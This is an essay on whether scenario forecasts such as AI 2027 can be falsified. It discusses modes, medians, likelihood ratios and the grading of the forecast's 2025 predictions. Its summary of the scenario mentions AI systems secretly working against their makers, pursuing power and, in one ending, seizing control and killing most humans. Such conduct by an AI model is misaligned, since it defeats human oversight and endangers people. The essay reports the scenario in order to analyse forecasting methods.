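# Can AI scenario forecasts be falsified when their authors say they are not the median outcome?

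## What a scenario forecast claims

A scenario forecast is a dated, connected account of how events might unfold, published by its authors as a claim about the real future. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is *AI 2027*, which the small nonprofit AI Futures Project put online on 3 April 2025. The title gives the year in which AI systems overtake people at every kind of mental work in the story. The writers thought this would probably happen later in reality. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" at publication and that their medians, the dates they thought it was equally likely to happen before or after, were "somewhat longer". Scott Alexander, one of the five writers, had hinted at this at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post whose subtitle allowed for 2028.

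Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, wrote that they had worked to fill the AI 2027 story with "concrete, falsifiable predictions". The writers gave their goal as "predictive accuracy", and in AI Futures Project's *About Us* they invited anyone who disagreed with a forecast to bet against them. Yet the scenario can seem impossible to falsify, because they named 2027 as the year superhuman AI arrives but put their median estimates later. Whether it can be falsified depends on what people assert when they tell a dated story and say it is not their median expectation.

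Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote it in a livelier style. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses its models on AI research. By early 2026 those models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In February 2027 China steals one of them. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, a system that does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies, which help build their successors. A system that beats human researchers at every part of AI research follows in August, and superintelligence, which the writers define as AI "much better than the best human at every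 cognitive task", arrives in December. The story splits in two before then, in October, when a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using a model that the safety team suspects of working against its makers. In the "race" ending, as AI Futures Project tells it, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, the American and Chinese AIs end up in charge of everything, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly all humans with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design and humans keep control, though Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's 2026 sequel, describe the alternative to extinction as an irreversible concentration of power.

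### One curve and three labels

Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 divides 100% probability among the years in which superintelligence might arrive. The figures below are invented.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 2% | 2% |
| 2027 | 18% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 15% | 52% |
| 2030 | 11% | 63% |
| 2031 | 8% | 71% |
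| 2032 | 6% | 77% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 13% | 90% |
| After 2040, or never | 10% | 100% |

Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the date she thinks superintelligence is equally likely to arrive before or after, is late in 2029, where the right-hand column passes 50%. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines "modal year" and "median arrival date" in the same way. The median is two years later than the mode because superintelligence cannot arrive much before 2027 if the forecaster is writing in 2025, but it could arrive decades after, and the small probabilities of those later years add up. A percentile generalises the median. The 20th percentile is the date by which she gives arrival a 20% chance, here the end of 2027, and the 90th is the end of 2040. A tail case is an outcome towards one end of the distribution,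 such as the fastest 20% or 10%.

She could truthfully describe her curve by saying "2027 is my mode", "2027 is my fast case" or "2027 is plausible", but these statements commit her to very different claims.

When she says "2027 is my mode," she ranks 2027 above every other single year, but she doesn't say how far above or how likely 2027 is. She gives 2027 18% and 2028 17%, and a colleague who gave 2027 a 90% chance could use exactly the same words. If she moved two points from 2027 to 2028, her mode would become 2028 while her median stayed where it was. The mode also depends on how she groups the years. In two-year blocks, 2028 and 2029 together have 32%, while 2026 and 2027 together have at most 20%. So she can sincerely call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is an 80% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of it.

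"2027 is my fast case" refers to the right-hand column. It puts arrival by the end of 2027 among the fastest fifth of outcomes, so arrival will probably come later. The label doesn't identify the most likely year. Someone whose most likely year was 2032 could also call 2027 a fast case, but would be wrong to call it a mode. Of the three labels, this one gives the most information about the chance of a later arrival, provided the forecaster says how fast "fast" is. Scenarios in the fastest 20% and the fastest 2% of outcomes are both fast cases, but a reader making plans would want to treat them differently.

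A plausibility claim is a statement that something could happen, with no probability attached. "2027 is plausible" fits the invented curve, but so do "2029 is plausible" and "2035 is plausible". The claim about 2027 would still be true if the forecaster cut the chance from 18% to 5% or raised it to 70%. It excludes only the view that the event is next to impossible.

People have described AI 2027 in more than one of these ways. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) presented it as a fictional account of what could happen, which is a claim about plausibility. The website calls the scenario a "best guess". In the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe redrafting until they had a story they "thought was plausible". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible at its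 level of detail. "Best guess" is the most ambiguous of these phrases, since it could mean a mode, a median or just the version of events the writers found easiest to believe.

A forecaster who mentions 2027 in one interview and 2029 in the next may be quoting the mode and the median of one unchanged probability curve. AI Futures Project complained that newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, had compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model run with median settings, and reported the whole gap as a change of mind. Some of the change was real. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work people do, was 2028 when the scenario came out and the end of 2030 by January 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the newsletter thezvi, reported that the team has since moved back towards earlier dates. The April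 2025 forecast should be judged by the medians held that month, which lay beyond 2027, because later revisions cannot make it right or wrong.

### What a missed date refutes

If 2027 ended without any company having a superhuman coder, let alone a superintelligence, something in AI 2027 would be false. To identify what, it helps to distinguish the outcome claim, the probability claim and the reasoning that produced them both.

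An outcome claim states that a described event will happen by a given date, and a scenario contains many such claims. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, and in March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder. If the coder does not exist by the end of 2027, the claim about March is false, whatever label the story carries. The label does affect how badly a false claim reflects on the writers. Kokotajlo's team described the story as "one of many possible futures" and wrote two endings that cannot both happen, so a careful reader knew from the start that some of its statements would fail. Lifland told AXRP that one motive for the second ending was a worry that a single ending would make the team look more confident than they were. Writers who have already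 said that a date is probably too early lose little credibility when it proves to be too early, which is why their forecasts can seem safe from falsification.

A forecast can be judged wrong only through resolution, which is the decision, under rules fixed beforehand, on whether the predicted event happened. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the AI company Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 a more exact meaning, so that events could prove it true or false, before putting its chance at around 6%. The superintelligence in AI 2027 would need a similarly exact definition, because "every cognitive task" doesn't specify which tasks count or who judges performance.

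A probability claim states how likely an event is. The invented forecaster gave 20% to arrival by the end of 2027, so if the year ends without it, she has seen the result to which she gave 80%. Her 20% could still have been a bad number, since perhaps the evidence available in 2025 supported 3%, or 50%. The miss alone can't settle that, though it would be much stronger evidence against a rival's forecast of 95%. The usual check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events to which a forecaster gives 20% should happen about 20% of the time. That check needs many forecasts, and the year in a story's title provides only one. A bare plausibility claim can't be checked this way because it has no stated probability.

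The reasoning behind the forecast can be considered separately. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo's team started from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR had found that this length doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and every four months from 2024. The team assumed that doubling times would keep shrinking, so that by March 2027 AI systems could complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person years. They combined that trend with an estimate of the gap between METR's tasks and real work. For each later step, from coder to researcher to superintelligence, AI Futures Project first estimated how long it would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortened the estimate to account for AI help.

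Critics can challenge any link in that chain without waiting for the end of 2027, and the team has already revised parts of it before any deadline passed. In July 2025 the team reported updates that moved their median a year and a half later. Lifland attributes his own shift that month partly to corrections to the timelines model. In December 2025 they replaced a graph because they had generated its curve incorrectly.

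The date in a forecast can also be right or wrong independently of the argument for it. A government might halt large training runs in early 2027, which would delay the superhuman coder even if the team had read every trend correctly. Or the coder might arrive in March 2027 by a method nobody on the team had considered, and the argument would then deserve little credit for the correct date. AI 2027 contains a similar case, which its writers noticed. In the story, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in written English and start passing themselves dense strings of numbers, called neuralese, that humans cannot easily read. The writers said that if this does not happen, some other development might play the same part. But if the AIs that first automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, they wrote, people would spot misbehaviour much more easily, and the story would be "importantly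 different and more optimistic". Superhuman coding could then arrive on schedule, but the story's path from there to the race ending would look much less plausible.

A missed date refutes the outcome claim but leaves the probability claim and the reasoning still to test. The AI 2027 team called its forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends, and AI Futures Project described April 2027 as the last point in the story that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. December 2027 falls in the part the team had least confidence in, so most of the useful evidence should be sought earlier. Some is already available for the better-grounded part. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measured progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the pace in the story, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

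## What one outcome can show about a probability claim

The hypothetical forecaster gives a 20% probability to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Nothing observed in 2027 can contradict that forecast, because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 leaves both outcomes possible. Judging her forecast by the outcome requires either a rule for treating improbable outcomes as refutations or a rival forecast to compare with hers.

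### Rules for rejecting a probability

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some observation could refute it, but probability claims seemed to fail this test. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he imagined testing the hypothesis that a coin lands heads half the time and getting heads on every toss. People would drop the hypothesis, he wrote, but the tosses would not contradict it. About one in a million sets of twenty fair coin tosses comes up all heads, so someone who keeps tossing should expect to see one eventually. More such runs would not contradict the hypothesis either, because a defender can count them all as parts of one longer and rarer run. Popper admitted that this looked like "a fatal blow" to his theory of method, because physicists do test probability claims and reject some of them.

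Popper saw that if nobody ever rejected a probability claim, a theorist could say that particles move at random and that the law of gravity is a coincidence, bound to turn up if the universe lasts long enough. He therefore proposed a rule of method that scientists should never attribute a reproducible effect to an accumulation of accidents. He accepted that all the molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly gather in one part of it. A physicist who saw this once could not reproduce it, and so could not rule out a mistake in the observation. But if the deviation recurred whenever the physicist repeated the experiment, the probability estimate would count as falsified.

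Popper's rule requires a result that the hypothesis makes extremely improbable and that experimenters can reproduce. A missed deadline in 2027 meets neither condition, because the forecaster expected the miss and nobody can repeat the year.

An older rule, Cournot's principle, applies to single events. The French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot wrote in 1843, in the statistician Glenn Shafer's translation, that a physically impossible event is one with an infinitely small probability, and that only this remark connects the mathematics of probability with phenomena. Shafer gives the modern form of the principle as saying that an event of small or zero probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Bruno (2024), in *Cournot’s principle for measure-theoretic probability*, applies the principle to likely events, stating that an event with a probability close to 1 will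 almost certainly occur in a single trial.

The condition "in advance" is essential. The winning ticket in a million-ticket lottery had a one-in-a-million chance, but its win refutes nothing because nobody had picked it out beforehand. Critics answer that someone could predict before the draw, one ticket at a time, that each ticket will lose, and be certain to be wrong once. According to Shafer (2024), many mathematicians and philosophers consider this lottery paradox decisive, and Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms call Cournot's principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". Shafer defends it. The dispute hardly affects the 20% claim, because 20% is only slightly less than the chance of two heads in two coin tosses, and nobody considers that a small probability. The principle could be used against a forecaster who had given superintelligence a 99.9% chance of arriving by 2027, if it did not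 arrive.

Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science, tried to turn Popper's decision into an exact rule, and Popper added a note in 1972 calling the attempt a most important contribution. Gillies wanted to connect probability with experiment through falsifiability rather than through a definition of probability. He began with a rule he traced to d'Alembert and Buffon, that a hypothesis should be rejected if the observed event had a low probability under it, but he found a counterexample. If a fair coin is tossed a million times, the probability of exactly 500,000 heads is about 0.0008, so the rule would reject the fair-coin hypothesis on the result that fits it best.

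Gillies therefore added a comparison with the other possible results. The observed result must fall in a region that is improbable as a whole under the hypothesis, and every result in that region must be much less probable than the most probable result. A count of 502,000 heads meets both conditions. With a fair coin, the chance of a count at least that far from 500,000 is about 6 in 100,000, and 502,000 is about 3,000 times less probable than 500,000.

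A forecast about one event has only two possible results. Under Gillies's rule, neither result by the end of 2027 could falsify the claim of the forecaster who said 20%. Non-arrival is the more probable result on her forecast, so it can never fall in the region for rejection. Arrival is a quarter as probable as non-arrival, and its 20% is well above the 5% that statisticians commonly use as a cut-off. A sceptic who said 1% runs a greater risk of being falsified, because arrival would fall below the cut-off and be only 1/99 as probable as non-arrival.

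Even that application stretches the rule, because Gillies meant it for repeatable conditions. Suárez explains in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories* that, for Gillies, objective probabilities belong to long sequences of trials under such conditions, and the probability of a single case can only be subjective. Suárez adds that no sequence of results, however long, could conclusively falsify a probability assigned to one particular trial. In theories that tie probability to frequency, the probability also depends on which group is counted. In Suárez's example, a person's chance of dying of a heart attack at 40 depends on whether we count that person among men, smokers or Europeans. Superintelligence by 2027 could be grouped with technologies that their makers thought were three years away, or with extrapolations of steady trends, and those groups might have very different success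 rates.

### Comparing two forecasters

A single outcome can provide some evidence about which of two forecasts is better. Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 20% chance and forecaster B gives it 1%. The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to the observed outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. If the event does not happen, B had given that outcome 99% and A had given it 80%, so the ratio is 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24 to 1 in B's favour. If it happens, the ratio is 0.20/0.01, or 20 to 1 in A's favour.

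The table repeats the calculation for one forecaster who gave the event a 50% chance and another who gave it 90%. The last column is for a reader who initially thought B and the other forecaster were equally likely to have the right probability.

| Forecast compared with B's 1% | Event does not happen | Event happens | Reader's confidence in B after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.24 to 1 for B | 20 to 1 against B | 55% |
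| 50% | 2 to 1 for B | 50 to 1 against B | 66% |
| 90% | 9.9 to 1 for B | 90 to 1 against B | 91% |

A tail label protects a forecaster because a miss is weaker evidence against a low probability than against a high one. Relative to B, one miss counts against A by 1.24 to 1, and against the forecaster who said 90% by 9.9 to 1. About eleven separate misses at 20% would count against A as heavily as one miss counts against that forecaster. Comparing A with a better rival than B would change little. Someone who had ruled the event out would have given the miss 100%, and would beat A by only 1/0.80, or 1.25 to 1. In general, if a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, one miss can count against them by at most 1/(1 − *p*) to 1, whoever the rival is.

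A loses almost nothing if she is wrong and gains a great deal if she is right, which can look like a trick when one forecast is considered alone. If B's number is correct, A will get her 20-to-1 result only once in a hundred such forecasts and will take the small loss in the other 99. The label protects her from a single miss but not from a long record of them, which can be measured by scoring many forecasts.

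Betting gives the same numbers. A should consider 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event does not happen, and 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. Suppose B splits $100 between the tickets in proportion to his own probabilities, spending $99 on the first kind and $1 on the second. He ends with $123.75 if the event does not happen and $5 if it does, so in either case his money is multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

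Shafer recommends testing by betting in place of small probabilities, because he thinks its principles apply more broadly. SIPTA, a society that studies imprecise probability, taught a version of the idea at its school that links it to Cournot's principle (SIPTA 2008). An event of small probability is equivalent to a betting strategy that multiplies the money at risk by a large factor, so Cournot's principle becomes the claim that nobody will succeed in doing this. A sceptic who turned $100 into $10,000 by betting at A's prices would have a serious case against her probabilities, but one who made $23.75 would not.

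### Whether a comparison can refute anything

A likelihood ratio ranks two forecasts, but both may be bad. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) makes this objection to the whole method. For any result, someone can find a hypothesis that made it more probable than the tested hypothesis did, unless the tested hypothesis made it as probable as possible. If the event did not happen in 2027, anyone could then invent a forecaster C who had given it a 0% chance. C would fit the result better than both A and B, even if the true chance had been 40%, so a rule of favoring the better fit does not prevent such mistakes.

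Popper set a stricter standard. *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2019) describes his view that scientists look for bold conjectures rather than highly probable hypotheses, and make severe attempts to refute them. A's forecast is bold in one sense, because a 20% chance of superintelligence within three years is startling. But it is safe to assert, because neither the arrival of superintelligence by the deadline nor its absence would force her to withdraw the forecast.

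Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives, have an answer to the objection about C. Under Bayes's rule, a reader multiplies the odds they held before the result by the likelihood ratio. Galavotti gives the example of a factory in which one machine makes half of the output. When a defective piece turns up, the probability that this machine made it rises from 1/2 to 3/5, because one of the other two machines is more reliable. The same calculation applies to C. If a reader in 2025 saw no good reason to rule superintelligence out completely and gave C very little credence, a likelihood ratio of 1.25 to 1 would still leave C with very little.

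This answer is weakest in its choice of starting odds. Galavotti calls fixing them the crucial step and notes that it is debated. Two readers could see the same miss, do the arithmetic correctly, and still disagree. A reader who began by trusting A four times as much as B would still trust her about 3.2 times as much after the miss, while one who began by favoring B would favor B slightly more.

People also disagree about what A's 20% describes. Dawid's *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* explains that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave meaning only to observable events and quantities, and used bets, scoring rules and decisions to measure a person's uncertainty about them. On his view, the 20% is a fact about A, and there is no true probability of superintelligence in 2027. Popper thought that a rational gambler tries to estimate objective odds, so the odds are what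 the gambler's belief is about, not a measure of how strong it is. If Popper was right, A's 20% could be mistaken even though no single outcome would show it.

The objection is correct about the word "falsified", since a ratio of 1.24 to 1, or even 100 to 1, doesn't logically falsify a claim. But the rejection rules don't do that either. According to *Statistical tests* (2016), rejecting a statistical hypothesis means concluding that it is false, and evidence can justify that conclusion without entailing it. For a one-off event at 20%, the rejection rules lead to no conclusion, while the comparison provides weak evidence. The weak evidence is more useful, mainly because a reader can combine it with evidence from other comparisons.

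### Adding more claims

Suppose A publishes ten claims at 20% each, B gives each of them 1%, and all ten fail. If the claims are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, their probabilities of failure multiply. A gave ten failures out of ten a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%, and B gave it about 90%, so the result favours B by about 8.4 to 1. After fourteen failures out of fourteen, the ratio is nearly 20 to 1 and A's probability for the run is 4.4%, so even a rule with a 5% cut-off would reject her numbers.

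If one of the ten claims comes true and nine fail, the evidence instead favours A by about 3 to 1, because she expected about two in ten such claims to come true and B expected only one in a hundred. Someone has to fix the list of claims before the results come in. Popper remarked that nothing is easier than to select statistical evidence that favours a hypothesis, and a critic could just as easily pick out the ten worst predictions in a long scenario.

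The larger difficulty is that the milestones in AI 2027 are not independent. Each system helps to build the next, so if the superhuman coder is late, the later systems will probably be late too. A reader who counts each delay as a new failure will be counting the same evidence several times.

Suppose A thinks there is a 25% chance that AI research speeds up sharply. If it does, each of her ten events has an 80% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, none of them can happen. Each event therefore has a 20% chance overall. B uses the same model but gives the speed-up only a 1.25% chance, so each event has a 1% chance. If all ten events fail, A had given that result a 75% chance and B had given it almost 99%. The result favors B by only about 1.3 to 1, compared with 8.4 to 1 if the events were independent. The ten failures show fairly conclusively that the speed-up did not happen, which A had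 already considered the likely outcome.

Successes overlap as evidence just as failures do. Ten successes would favour A by about ten trillion to one if they were independent, but in the shared model they favour A by only 20 to 1, the same as a single success. Supporters of a fast scenario who count each correct prediction about coding ability as separate evidence make the same mistake as critics who count each delay separately.

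Critics could look for claims with separate causes. The Chinese theft and the Washington protest in AI 2027 depend partly on espionage and politics, so they might not happen even in a year of very fast technical progress. But such claims are less informative about the speed of AI. If several turned out false, that could show that the writers are poor judges of politics while providing almost no evidence against their view of superintelligence.

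### Evidence before the deadline

Readers also don't have to wait for the deadline if the scenario requires an earlier event. Suppose A's fast path, to which she gives a 20% chance, should produce a milestone by the end of 2026, such as an AI system that can carry out a month-long research project without help. She thinks the milestone has a 90% chance of appearing on time if the world is on the fast path and a 30% chance if it is not.

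At the end of 2026 the milestone has not appeared. Its absence had a 10% chance on the fast path and a 70% chance on the slower paths, so it counts against the fast path by 7 to 1. A started with odds of 1 to 4 on the fast path and should now have odds of 1 to 28. Her probability for superintelligence by the end of 2027 should drop from 20% to about 3.4%, a year before the deadline. If the milestone had appeared, her probability should have risen to about 43%.

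The missing milestone is strong evidence against the story but weak evidence against A's original forecast. A gave the milestone a 42% chance across both paths. If B agrees with her about how the milestone depends on the path, but gives the fast path only a 1% chance, he gave the milestone about 31%. Its absence therefore favours B by only 1.2 to 1. Once the deadline has also passed, the total is 1.24 to 1, the same as if nobody had checked the milestone, so an early indicator of this kind provides some of the evidence sooner but doesn't increase the total.

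Critics can test A's forecast better with a milestone that she expects even if superintelligence arrives after 2027. Suppose she gave this milestone an overall probability of 80%, because it also lies on her median path, and B gave it 30%. If it did not happen, that would favour B by 0.70/0.20, or 3.5 to 1, which is much more than he could gain from superintelligence missing the 2027 deadline. The early steps of a scenario can therefore be easier to test than its ending. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as better grounded than the rest, so the fact that its authors' medians for superintelligence were after 2027 is a poor excuse for mistakes about 2025 and 2026.

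The two sides must also give the milestone different probabilities. Popper complained that the likelihood of a hypothesis can reach its maximum on very vague evidence. Suppose someone guesses that a die will land on six, then learns only that it landed on a number other than two. If the guess was right, that report had a 100% chance of being true, yet Popper's own measure of how well evidence supports a hypothesis gives this case just 1/10. Similarly, a scenario in which AI systems write more code in 2026 than in 2025 makes that increase nearly certain, but so does almost every rival forecast, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 to 1.

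A could respond to a missing milestone by saying that some other development might still bring superintelligence by 2027. AI 2027 made this kind of exception in advance by saying that something else might fill the role of neuralese. An exception stated beforehand weakens the test by an amount anyone can calculate. If A had said that the fast path could do without the milestone 40% of the time, its absence would have counted against that path by only 1.75 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. If she adds exceptions afterwards, there is no such limit on how much they can weaken the test. Popper held that a system's degree of falsifiability is zero when people are determined to rescue it with auxiliary hypotheses whenever it is in danger.

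## Why a chain of most likely steps is not the most likely outcome

AI 2027 contains dozens of events, and its writers could have thought each of them likely while expecting the story as a whole to be wrong. Suppose a story has ten details, and its writer gives each an 80% chance of coming true if the earlier ones have. The chance that all ten come true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Adding another uncertain detail lowers that chance, although experiments on the conjunction fallacy have found that extra detail often makes a story seem more likely.

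In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the same rule against the forecast. He supposed that its darker ending needed eight conditions, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. That answer depends heavily on his simplifying assumption that the conditions were independent. If the first had a 5% chance and each of the other seven had an 80% chance once the earlier ones were in place, the product would be about 1%, some 270 million times larger. Even a correct product would give the probability of only one route to superintelligence. Marcus wrote that the entire scenario falls apart if any single step fails, which is true of the story as written. But superintelligence could still arrive by a route the story leaves out, so it must be more likely than the story.

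A story with an 11% chance can still be the most likely one if every other complete story is less likely. But writers seldom compare complete stories. They ask what will probably happen next, write it down and ask again. A commenter under *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post that compared the scenario's first predictions with events, likened this to greedy sampling from a language model. Greedy sampling always picks the most probable next word, but that doesn't reliably produce the most probable text.

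Suppose an AI company has a 60% chance of keeping its new model secret and a 40% chance of releasing it. Secrecy would lead to one of five equally likely developments, while release would lead to one particular development 90% of the time. A writer who always picks the most likely next step would start with secrecy, and whichever development came next, the story would have a 12% chance of happening. Release followed by its most likely development has a 36% chance.

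### Adding up the likeliest durations

Chaining the most likely steps also produces dates that are too early. Suppose an invented project has five consecutive stages with independent durations. Each stage's duration has a median of 6 months and a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. With a spread (sigma) of 0.8, about two-thirds of durations fall between 2.7 and 13.4 months. The mode is the median multiplied by e^(−0.8²), or about 3.2 months, and the mean is the median multiplied by e^(0.8²/2), or about 8.3 months.

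| Months | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 3.2 | 6 | 8.3 |
| Sum of the five stages' separate figures | 16 | 30 | 41 |
| Actual distribution of the total | about 32 | about 38 | 41 |

Someone who gives each of the five stages its most likely duration will expect the project to take about 16 months. The stages' means add up to the mean of the total, but their modes and medians do not add in this way. The variances of independent stages also add, which gives the total a standard deviation of 17.5 months. A lognormal curve with the same mean and standard deviation approximates the true distribution fairly well, and it has its mode near 32 months and its median near 38. The chance of finishing within 16 months is below 2%, because each stage has only about a 21% chance of finishing by its mode and all five would have to be that quick on average.

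A commenter under *Checking in on AI-2027* explained that some steps will be faster than predicted and some slower, but a fast step can save only a limited amount of time, while a slow one can add much more.

The commenter allowed for exceptions when the steps are correlated. In the extreme case, a single cause speeds up or slows down all five stages by the same factor, so the total is five times the length of one stage. The mode of the total is then 16 months, the sum of the stages' modes, but the median is 30 months and the chance of finishing by the mode is still only 21%. The milestones in AI 2027 share causes, so the error for a 
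story like it would probably lie between this case and the case of independent stages.

Computer models can have a similar problem. AI Futures Project warns that the median result of many simulations sometimes differs significantly from the date its model gives when every parameter is set to its median value.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms described the AI 2027 team's method as imagining the most plausible next step each time. He thought this led to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. He argued that a war or strict regulation could delay AI by more than a hardware breakthrough could speed it up, so he placed the most likely story at the end of 2027 and the median one around 2030 or 2031.

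Lifland's account to AXRP suggests that the team didn't reach 2027 by adding up steps. The story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so they started with an estimate for the whole process. They then used their forecast of the later stages to help space out the milestones.

### Surprises that nobody chooses

Lifland described a different problem with listing the most likely thing at each point, which he called "a bit degenerate". If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include one. AI 2027 covers 33 months, from its publication in April 2025 to December 2027. The chance of no such event in that time is 0.97^33, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance of at least one. With three independent kinds of shock, each at 3% a month, the chance of avoiding them all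 is about 5%.

Another commenter under *Checking in on AI-2027* described an image in which each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely single image is completely black, but almost all the probability belongs to images that are about 49% white. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the number of white ones would fall between 4,800 and 5,000 about 95% of the time. Each of those images is far less likely than the black one, but there are so many of them that the black one would almost never appear. The commenter added that correlations between neighbouring pixels, or between successive events, don't remove the problem. Extreme correlations would remove it, because if all the pixels had to match, the image would be black 51% of the time.

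Harms thought AI 2027 was unrealistically smooth for this reason. He wrote that adding a few strange and important events would have made its level of strangeness more realistic, but would have made the scenario less realistic in another way, because those particular events were unlikely to happen.

The team did not always choose the most likely event. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AIs would be misaligned (have goals their makers did not intend). They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, the AIs in the story come to value things that help with almost any goal, such as power and knowledge, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team also tried to include enough extraordinary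 events, each of which gave critics something else to call far-fetched, though Lifland now thinks they probably included too few.

In the discussion under *Checking in on AI-2027*, a member of the team said that they mostly chose events by intuition, without calculating probabilities, and that the most likely choice often depended on how they divided up the possibilities. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of having the goals its makers intended and a 70% chance of having some other goal, spread evenly over ten candidates. If a writer compares all eleven possibilities at once, the intended goals are the most likely, at 30% against 7% for each of the others. But a writer who first asks whether the AI is misaligned, as the team did, will answer yes and then choose one of the 7% goals.

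They handled breakthroughs in a similar way. No particular algorithmic improvement was likely in any given month, so choosing the most likely outcome for each month might have produced no breakthroughs at all. Instead, they assumed that some would come before the superhuman coder and picked the ones they thought most likely, which were neuralese and a shared memory bank for the AIs.

The same team member said that "mode" referred only to the most likely year for the superhuman coder, and that a mode was not well defined for most of the story's other choices. So when the writers called 2027 their modal year, they were not claiming that this plot was more likely than any other.

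### What to test instead of the details

The failure of one detail in such a story is weak evidence against its writers, and a critic learns more from how many details fail. If ten details each have an 80% chance of coming true, whatever happens to the others, the writers should expect two to fail, and there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Six or more failures would have only about a 0.6% chance, and would count heavily against the 80% figures.

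*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a sympathetic critique, grants that all detailed predictions contain errors but still disputes specific claims. Its first core disagreement is with the claim that OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, which the critic considered plausible but too fast. That objection would still matter if most of the plot changed, because many different stories could include the same speed-up.

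The commenter who gave the image example took a general remedy from statistical mechanics. Physicists study observable quantities, such as pressure, that huge numbers of particle arrangements in a box have in common, and have no use for the most likely exact arrangement. A forecaster can likewise choose a quantity that summarises many possible stories, such as the commenter's example of the number of breakthroughs by a given date, and find its mode. Such quantities are called coarse variables.

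In the monthly shock example, the most likely exact history of the 33 months contains no shocks. It is 32 times as likely as a history with one shock in a specified month. But the shock could fall in any of the 33 months, so the most likely number of shocks is one (37.4%), just ahead of none (36.6%).

The date of a milestone is also a coarse variable, since a superhuman coder could arrive in 2028 by thousands of different routes. A forecaster can give an 80% chance that the date falls within a certain range, and an arrival outside that range would count against the forecast. Judging forecasts this way still requires rival forecasts that differ. One commenter under *Checking in on AI-2027* doubted that even a hardcore sceptic would have predicted a much larger error for mid-2025. If so, the early results are poor evidence for either side. The post's writer wished that someone had published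 a much slower scenario with predictions for the same tests.

### Choosing the variables after publication

AI 2027 contains many numbers that could serve as coarse variables, but someone has to choose which ones to use and how to weight them. Lifland and Kokotajlo made some of those choices in February 2026, when they graded its predictions for 2025. They expressed each result as a pace, with 100% meaning that progress had matched the scenario. They got between 58% and 66% when they combined the results by category, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they combined the 15 individual predictions. They preferred the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central to tracking AI progress.

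That choice greatly changes any date a reader works out from the grade. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of that pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. At 84%, it would arrive after about 27 months, in July 2027.

Outside graders have to make similar choices. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded in October 2025 that the predictions for August had come true in September. For OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, it used scores from a newer version that corrected bugs in the original. A commenter objected that this made the forecast look more accurate, because Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, had scored 28% on the old version and about 36% on the new one. The writer replied that OpenAI's Operator had scored lower on the new version, 31% instead of 38%.

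They also disagreed about SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The post counted a score of 82% from late September, which the model achieved with several parallel attempts at each problem. The commenter doubted that such scores should count, and calculated that even if they did, progress had been a third slower than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a best score of 74.5% in their own grading.

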